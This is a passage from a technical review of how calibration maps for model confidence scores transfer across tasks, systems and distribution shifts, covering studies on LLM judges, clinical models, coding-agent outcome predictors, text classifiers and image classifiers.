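where each φⱼ(x) is a feature, such as the topic or length of a question. A penalty on the size of the coefficients δⱼ sets most of them to zero, and the remaining features are the suspected causes.

This form suits calibration because the developer can use the map's log-odds as the starting point. But a calibration map may need such a correction even without a shift. In the source, answers to long questions with a score of 0.8 were right only 50% of the time, so their correction would already be −1.39. The SGShift-A variant fits one correction shared by source and target and another for the target alone. Only the target correction is evidence of concept shift, so this variant is the better choice for a calibration map.

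Lyu and colleagues tested their methods on three medical datasets after changing the effect of randomly chosen features. They measured the chance that a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one. When only a few features had changed, their best variant scored between 0.86 and 0.99, while the best competing method scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On hospital expense data, this variant found more than half of the changed features with 100 target examples and more than 85% with 500, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

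On the same datasets with their natural shifts, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance using less than a third of the features. Reweighting by input recovered at most 15%, and reweighting by label less than 25% on average. Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate or label shift alone can't explain the losses. But they suspect that they had too few examples for input reweighting to work, so its failure is weak evidence of concept shift.

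### Accuracy alone cannot identify concept shift

A fall in accuracy does not establish concept shift, although developers sometimes infer it from one. Accuracy also fell in the example of short and long questions, where no question became harder. Concept shift can also leave accuracy unchanged, as in the earlier example where the reliability curve reversed.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on orders from before February 2020, validated them on orders from February to July 2020 and tested them on later orders. The paper mainly examined prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The share that did fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points from validation to test, depending on the task. Standard shift detectors flagged a shift on all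 eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the fall.

Lee also classified the shift in each task. The table combines these labels with the change in calibration error, which Lee measured for seven tasks:

| Predicted quantity | Accuracy change in points, as reported | Rise in calibration error | Lee's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping condition | +11.9 | 0.408 | Covariate and concept |
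| Sales group | +1.0 | 0.176 | Mainly covariate |
| Payment terms | +4.0 | 0.629 | Mainly covariate |
| Plant | −8.7 | 0.131 | Mainly covariate |
| Shipping point | +13.1 | 0.073 | Covariate and concept |
| Delivery terms, whole order | +7.6 | 0.350 | Covariate and concept |
| Delivery terms, single item | +63.4 | Not measured | Covariate and concept |
| Sales office | −0.2 | 0.104 | Mainly covariate |

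Every task at +7.6 or above in the accuracy column has the concept label, and no other task does. It is unclear whether a positive number means that accuracy fell or rose, because Lee calls the column "Acc Drop" but defines it as test accuracy minus validation accuracy and treats +11.9 as an improvement. If positive numbers are falls, the labels follow the mistaken rule that a large fall means concept shift. If they are improvements, the tasks with the concept label became more accurate, and the only task whose accuracy clearly fell does not have the label.

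Neither reading provides evidence about P(Y|X). That would require comparing accuracy at the same inputs, and Lee reports no overlap between training and test data for three of six features in some tasks and six of seven in others. But the paper is inconsistent about this overlap, because it also reports that 61% of the sales organisations found in either period appear in both. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration here, since the largest rise in calibration error was for payment terms, a task without the concept label.

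### Refit at once or find the cause first?

Once target labels show that a map is wrong, the developer can refit it without knowing why it is wrong. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in medicine in *Against reflexive recalibration*. They define reflexive recalibration as a mathematical adjustment that researchers make in response to miscalibration without considering its causes.

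Their main example is a cancer model developed at Hospital A that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals evaluate tissue samples differently. Researchers refit the model to Hospital B's data. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the original model is better than the refitted one for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model will soon be better even at Hospital B.

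Knowing the cause of a shift can also help when a model moves to a new setting, even before anyone collects outcomes there. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model that used family history. Research studies recorded nearly every affected relative, while ordinary clinics tended to record only serious cases, so a recorded family history indicated a higher risk in clinics than in the studies.

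The reason to refit promptly is that people use the wrong probabilities until then. *Calibration* (2019), a paper on medical prediction models that Swaminathan and colleagues criticise, recommends considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated in a new setting. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, recommends considering one whenever it could meaningfully improve a model's usefulness to patients and doctors.

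*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every strategy it tested for regularly updating a model did better overall than leaving the model alone. Refitting the whole model never did better than simple recalibration and often needed much more data. These results support frequent small corrections, but they don't show whether a correction fitted in one place will work in another.

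Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has examined the causes and acknowledge that a full investigation may be impractical, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first. If wrong probabilities are already causing harm and the developer trusts the new labels, a small correction is reasonable while the investigation continues. The developer should keep the old map in case the cause is temporary.

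If the labels or inputs may be faulty, the developer should check them before refitting. For example, if a new automatic grader marks "1,000" as wrong because its answer key contains "1000", a map refitted to those grades would give low probabilities to right answers. Similarly, refitting the hospital readmission model would have adapted it to the incorrectly matched count of emergency visits, while correcting the count removed part of the problem at its source.

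## What happened when maps were moved between real tasks and systems?

Moving a map to a new task or system sometimes improved a model's confidence scores and sometimes made them worse, and in most tests nobody could tell which kind of shift was responsible. The fullest evidence on language models comes from Afrin and Shihab, who asked thirteen models to judge answers from eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summarization, programming and TruthfulQA. Each model rated each answer's correctness from 0 to 1.

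Afrin and Shihab moved calibration maps between eight tasks, which give 56 ordered pairs of source and target. Their main experiment used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, for 448 transfers. They repeated it with candidate answers from a second model (another 448), with four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters (224), and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (56). This made 1,176 transfers in total.

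### Shifts created on purpose

Afrin and Shihab also tested the standard corrections under shifts they controlled. They resampled or relabelled real records from the twelve smaller judges and measured the average Brier score on simulated target answers. For comparison, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Shift | Source Platt map | Exact correction | Estimated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
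| Covariate, map too simple for the curve | 0.324 | 0.257 | 0.256 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Concept | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.313 |

The label shift row uses the expectation-maximisation method for its correction, and the other three rows use importance weighting. Weighting worked in the first row, as the weighting identity predicts. In the second row it had almost nothing to correct, because the Platt map already followed the curve well enough.

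Neither covariate test covers the more serious problem, in which the mix of inputs that share a score changes. Afrin and Shihab changed only how often each score occurred and left the reliability curve unchanged. The tests therefore show that weighting can compensate for a map that is too simple, but not that it can correct for a change in the curve.

The label-shift test lowered the share of right answers by 25 percentage points. Expectation-maximisation achieved about a third of the improvement possible with the exact class weights. These judges separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61 in the main experiment, so a weak result is unsurprising even though the label-shift assumption held. No correction helped under concept shift, in line with the impossibility proof.

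### Natural moves between tasks

For the real transfers, Afrin and Shihab split the 40 questions of each task into 24 and 16. They fitted the source map on 24 source answers and tested it on 24 target answers. The other 16 target answers supplied labels for the methods that need them. The table covers the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as worse if the map gives a higher Brier score than the raw scores do.

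| Method | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.414 | |
| Temperature, fitted on the source task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the source task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Platt, fitted on the source task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt with importance weights | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt with the label-shift correction | 0.437 | 49% |
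| Temperature, fitted on 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt, fitted on 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |

Temperature scaling improved on the raw scores, but a constant prediction of 0.5 would have beaten the raw scores easily and the source temperature as well. Only the temperature fitted on target labels did slightly better than the constant, which scores 0.25. Much of the gain probably came from pulling overconfident scores towards 0.5, which limits the penalty for confident errors whatever the target's accuracy.

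Platt scaling has no such protection, because its added constant carries the source's base rate into the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer a confidence equal to the source accuracy. If 21 of 24 source answers are right, such a map outputs 0.875 for every answer. On a target where 30% of answers are right, its Brier score is 0.54. With more source labels, fewer slopes would be close to zero, so Platt scaling's poor result is partly due to the small samples.

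Importance weighting changed nothing because the estimated weights were almost equal. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to a lack of overlap, but they looked for overlap only in the words of the questions. They might have found some if they had used a representation based on difficulty or answer length.

The label-shift correction did the most harm. It increased the Brier score by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.088, so it may do no harm on average. With the second set of answers, it made 59% of transfers worse. The method treats any change in the scores as a change in accuracy, so if a judge scores summaries higher than arithmetic answers whether or not they are right, it raises its estimate of the base rate. It also had only 16 unlabelled scores.

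Borrowed maps did more harm to the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, than to the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Those four had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt maps from another task raised it by 0.018 and made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt maps fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Source maps raised its score by 0.052, while maps fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and never did harm. One model is too few to show a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a borrowed map will help a newer judge.

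All these figures have several limits. Each transfer result is very noisy because there were only 40 questions per task and 24 per test. The 448 main transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and task, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. Almost all the judges were small, and the candidate answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two judges often failed to return a number. Their missing scores counted as 0.5, but excluding these cases changed the results little.

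The labels for summarization and TruthfulQA are also only a proxy for correctness, based on word overlap. A small Qwen model, apparently the same one that wrote the first set of answers, decided the borderline cases, which included 65% of the summaries. The main conclusion about target labels is more reliable than the individual numbers, because a temperature fitted on 16 target labels was the best method or tied for best in each of ten splits of the data.

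### Why the accuracy gap predicted little

Developers often take a large difference between source and target accuracy as a sign that a map has failed. If the map's average output equals accuracy in the source, this difference gives a lower limit on the calibration error in the target:

calibration error ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in the map's average output|

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and the map's average output falls from 80% to 75%. The map must then be off by at least 15 points on average. If its average output also falls to 60%, this minimum is zero and the map may be perfectly calibrated, even though accuracy fell by the same 20 points. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, as in the earlier example where the reliability curve reversed while accuracy stayed at 50%.

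The measured gap is also noisy, because Afrin and Shihab estimated accuracy from 16 answers in each setting, so the difference can have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The correlation between the gap and the change in the Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09.

They also found that reusing labels would have made the gap look more useful. The correlation rose to 0.44 when the target answers used to measure the gap were also among those used to measure the map's performance, because a chance run of wrong answers then increases both the gap and the apparent harm. Anyone testing a warning signal should therefore calculate it on different answers from those used to judge the map.

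The raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers was a better guide. When it was high, the corrected scores also tended to do badly on the other target answers, for both sets of candidate answers. But like the accuracy gap, it requires target labels, and a developer who has them can use them to fit a map.

### A certificate that rarely detects failure

Afrin and Shihab turned the lower limit into a certificate of failure, a test that rejects a map only when the labels show with high confidence that its calibration error exceeds a chosen tolerance. They subtract a margin for sampling error from the measured gap. With n labels in each setting, six candidate maps and 95% confidence, the certified error is

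|accuracy gap| − |change in average output| − |source accuracy − average source output| − 6ε, where ε = √(log(560) / (2n))

With 16 labels in each setting, the margin 6ε is 2.67, so the test cannot reject anything, because an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1. With 1,024 labels the margin is still 0.33, and the test can certify an error above 10 points only if the accuracy gap exceeds the change in the average output by at least 43 points.

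In simulations built from the real records, the test detected none of the maps with errors above 10 points when it had 256 labels or fewer, 2% with 512 labels, and 13% with 1,024. Its lower limit was never above the true error, so a rejection is trustworthy, but a map that passes may still be badly wrong. More labels would shrink the margin but would not reveal errors that cancel in the average. Most developers would do better to use the first 16 target labels to fit a temperature than to run this test.

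### Other moves between question sets

Other tests on language models also found that whether a map transfers depends on the source and target. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models on three sets of mathematics questions. Platt scaling and isotonic regression greatly reduced calibration error within a set, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labels. However, a map moved between sets or between models often worked in one direction but not the other.

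Calibration maps can transfer from one set to another but not back, because the two reliability curves need to agree only at scores that occur in the target. If one set produces scores from 0.5 to 1, the other produces scores only from 0.9 to 1, and the curves agree above 0.9, a map fitted on the first set works on the second. A map fitted on the second set has to extrapolate below 0.9 when applied to the first.

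A map fitted on another dataset can outperform one fitted on the target. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found this in some transfers of Platt maps among three datasets. It happened when the target's scores were only slightly miscalibrated, so its own labels were little help in fitting a map, while the source's scores were wrong in the same direction and more consistently. A developer who can't check the direction of the target's miscalibration can't tell whether this applies.

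*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests how well calibration maps learned without correctness labels transfer. The researchers asked a model each question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. One version of the method fits isotonic regression from the model's token probabilities to this agreement. The other first learns a new score from the model's internal state, then calibrates it the same way. The table gives average calibration errors after the maps were moved.

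| What changed | Token probabilities, no map | Map on token probabilities | Map on learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of mathematics questions | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Set of mathematics questions | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Set of general questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Moving the first kind of map between mathematics sets was worse than using no map, although its error was only 0.045 when fitted and tested on the same set. The learned score transferred better, with an error of 0.046 on the same set and 0.095 when moved to another. Similarly, Fedorova and colleagues found that when they moved predictors between benchmarks, information about how the model reached an answer helped more than a map of the score alone.

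Agreement between answers is a source of error because a model can repeat the same mistake. Agreement measured directly on 100 extra answers per question had an average calibration error of 0.141 on the general questions after the shift. Some of the remaining error in the last row therefore does not come from moving the map.

### Predicting whether a coding agent will succeed

The confidence score can also come from a separate model that monitors an agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that saves compute by stopping an agent's test run once the outcome seems clear. The system trains two classifiers on partial records of earlier runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. If developers use the classifiers on a new agent, their confidence may no longer match how often they are right.

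*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a system that predicts the outcome of an agent's run before it ends. The test used 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Cao trained the system on nine agents, corrected its scores with Platt scaling and applied it to the tenth. The system stopped a run when either classifier's confidence reached 0.95. Of its 2,822 early predictions, 2,638 were correct.

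Across all agents, confidence in success was 1.9 points too high, while confidence in failure was 10.6 points too high. Cao then applied the label-shift correction, which adds a constant to the log-odds, using each new agent's true success rate, and the gaps fell to 1.7 and 4.2 points. Differences in the agents' success rates therefore account for much of the overconfidence about failure, but a developer without labels would have to estimate those rates.

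Large errors remained for two agents. When the system predicted success for GPT-5 mini, its average confidence was 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Label shift would have had to divide the odds of success by about nine to explain this gap, but the actual change in base rate divided them by only about 2.5. After the correction, confidence was still 14 points too high. The system was also overconfident when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail.

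A poor predictor from one training run could have caused these errors, so Cao repeated the test, leaving out each pair of agents in turn. Each time, a single predictor trained on the other eight agents scored both of those left out. The median corrected gap was 0.138 for successes by GPT-5 mini, across nine pairings, and 0.111 for failures by Claude Opus 4.6, across eight. The errors always had the same sign. Making the stopping rule stricter, by raising its threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, increased the gap for GPT-5 mini from 0.113 to 0.170.

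These checks are not fully independent, because the pairings reuse the same runs of the target agent. Each result for Claude Opus 4.6 also rests on only 32 to 40 predictions. Cao chose the two cases from twenty combinations of agent and classifier using the same data that the later checks used, so the gaps may be somewhat smaller in new data.

Most agents showed no such problem. When one system scored two new agents, their corrected gaps differed by a median of 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures. Both medians are below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for broad differences. The second result is less certain because its 95% interval, 0.032 to 0.064, includes values above that threshold.

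The errors did not replicate on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, but the test provided too little data to confirm them or rule them out. The system trained on TerminalBench never predicted success for GPT-5 mini with 95% confidence, so there was no gap to measure. It made 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected gap for those predictions was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256, which includes both zero and the original gap of 0.111.

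### The same questions in altered text

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only how the text was written. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text, such as a customer's complaint, and gives a probability to each of several options. They fitted a binned map on clean text, then altered the same items, for example by adding typing errors, removing punctuation or cutting texts in half.

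Text in capital letters did the most damage. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and calibration error, averaged over question types, rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The map fitted on clean text reduced that error to 0.169, and a map fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. The clean-text map therefore achieved 63% of the improvement of refitting.

That figure probably overstates how well the old map transferred, because Laya was already poorly calibrated on clean text and the map corrected that older error too. A further-trained version of the model had an error of only 0.056 on clean text. Capital letters raised it to 0.202, the clean-text map lowered it to 0.160, and a refitted map lowered it to 0.091. The clean-text map therefore achieved only 38% of the reduction that refitting did.

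Khan and Misri also tested what happens when a whole set of questions is missing from the source data. They fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, which lowered the calibration error from 0.143 to 0.073 when every set appeared in both the fitting and the test data. When they left out one of seven sets at a time and tested on it, the error was 0.099. It rose on two sets, one multilingual and one about urgency. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when every set was in the fitting data, and 21 when the tested set was left out.

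A language model wrote all the questions and their labels, so the results measure agreement with that model's judgement. A second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. Real customer messages would probably vary more than these sets, which is a reason to give more weight to the harder test.

### Image classifiers

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from other sources. Most earlier studies had relied on artificial corruptions such as blur. These are the changes they studied:

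| Images | What changed | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | Subtypes within each class | 17 |
| Objects and animals (Entity30) | Subtypes within each class | 30 |
| Tissue slides | Staining method | 2 |
| Mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
| Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, share of each class | 2 |
| Retinal photographs | Scanner, patients, share of each class | 5 |
| Wild animals | Location, share of each class | 182 |
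| Photographs to drawings and paintings | Type of image, share of each class | 345 |

Four of the eight tasks combine a change in class shares with at least one other change, so neither covariate nor label shift describes them fully. In the first two rows, the target contains subtypes that the source lacks. Roschewitz and colleagues call this a population shift, but it is not subpopulation shift as defined here, because the source and target do not contain the same groups.

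The most reliable remedy for a single model was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the source data used for fitting the map, about one for every ten ordinary images, and label each as equally likely to belong to any class. Temperature scaling with these pictures worked at least as well under shift as a more complex method designed for shift. However, adding the pictures often made calibration on the source worse.

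A likely reason is that the texture pictures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence whatever the shift. This helps when a shift makes a model less accurate than its confidence suggests, but it would make calibration worse if the model was already underconfident on the target. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models, which usually lowers confidence on its own, adding texture pictures often made calibration under shift worse. For these averaged predictions, calibrating each model on ordinary source images before averaging worked best.

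The researchers report most calibration errors only as plots averaged over models, but some results differ by type of change. A method that adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image looks substantially improved calibration on mammograms from other scanners. It had little effect on the new subtypes or the chest X-rays, and with some maps it made calibration worse on tissue slides with different staining. On the two collections with new subtypes, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities halved the calibration error of uncorrected models. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated under shift, whichever map the researchers used.

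In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for a move between the same two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 source images. All four temperatures were below 1, which raised the networks' confidence.

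| Network | Condition | Target error, no map | Target error, source temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50 | Fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet-121 | Collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-121 | Fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 |

The changes are all within sampling error. The study emphasises that confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for example from 0.72 to 0.76, but any temperature below 1 raises confidence by definition. The more useful finding is that confidence was too low on the source data, with no evidence that it was too low on the target data. The study also counted uncertain diagnoses as positive in the source collection but left them out of the target, so some of the error may come from the labels and not from the patients or scanners.

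### Which kinds of shift did the tests establish?

Afrin and Shihab note that importance weighting can fail because of concept shift, but also because of missing overlap, poor weights or too little data. A failed correction therefore doesn't show which type of shift occurred. Some of the tests rule out more of these explanations than others.

| Test | What the researchers changed | What is known about the shift |
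|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab, simulations | Score frequencies, base rate or reliability curve | Type fixed by construction |
| Khan and Misri, altered text | Form of the text, same questions | New inputs; little or no overlap for capitalized text |
| Zollo and colleagues | Language or question set | New inputs; effect on P(Y\|X) unknown |
| Afrin and Shihab, natural transfers | Task | New inputs; P(Y\|X) cannot be compared without overlap |
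| Cao | Agent | Base rate changed; not the whole cause for two agents |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | Image source | Causes named, often several at once |

Strict label shift was impossible in the natural transfers between tasks because the input includes the question, and right answers to arithmetic problems do not have the same distribution as right answers about a passage of text. The label-shift correction only needs the scores of right and wrong answers to keep their distributions, and that condition could still have been met. The correction's failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the correction also did poorly in the simulation where label shift was certain.

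Cao's result for the two agents is better evidence that label shift was not the only change, because the correction used the true success rates and so had no error in its base rate. But the correction assumes that the source map was accurate at scores above 0.95, where a small error in the probability is a large error in the odds. The stopping rule also takes the first score in a run to cross the threshold, so it tends to select scores that are too high by chance. An unusual style of work by one agent could then look like a change in the relation between the record and the outcome.

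None of the natural tests showed that concept shift had occurred, and most lacked comparable inputs from both settings to check for it. Khan and Misri's test put text in capital letters, which should not change the correct option, so the fall in accuracy came from the model's response to unfamiliar input. The old map still failed to recover much of the lost calibration, so a map can become unreliable even when neither the facts nor the grading has changed.
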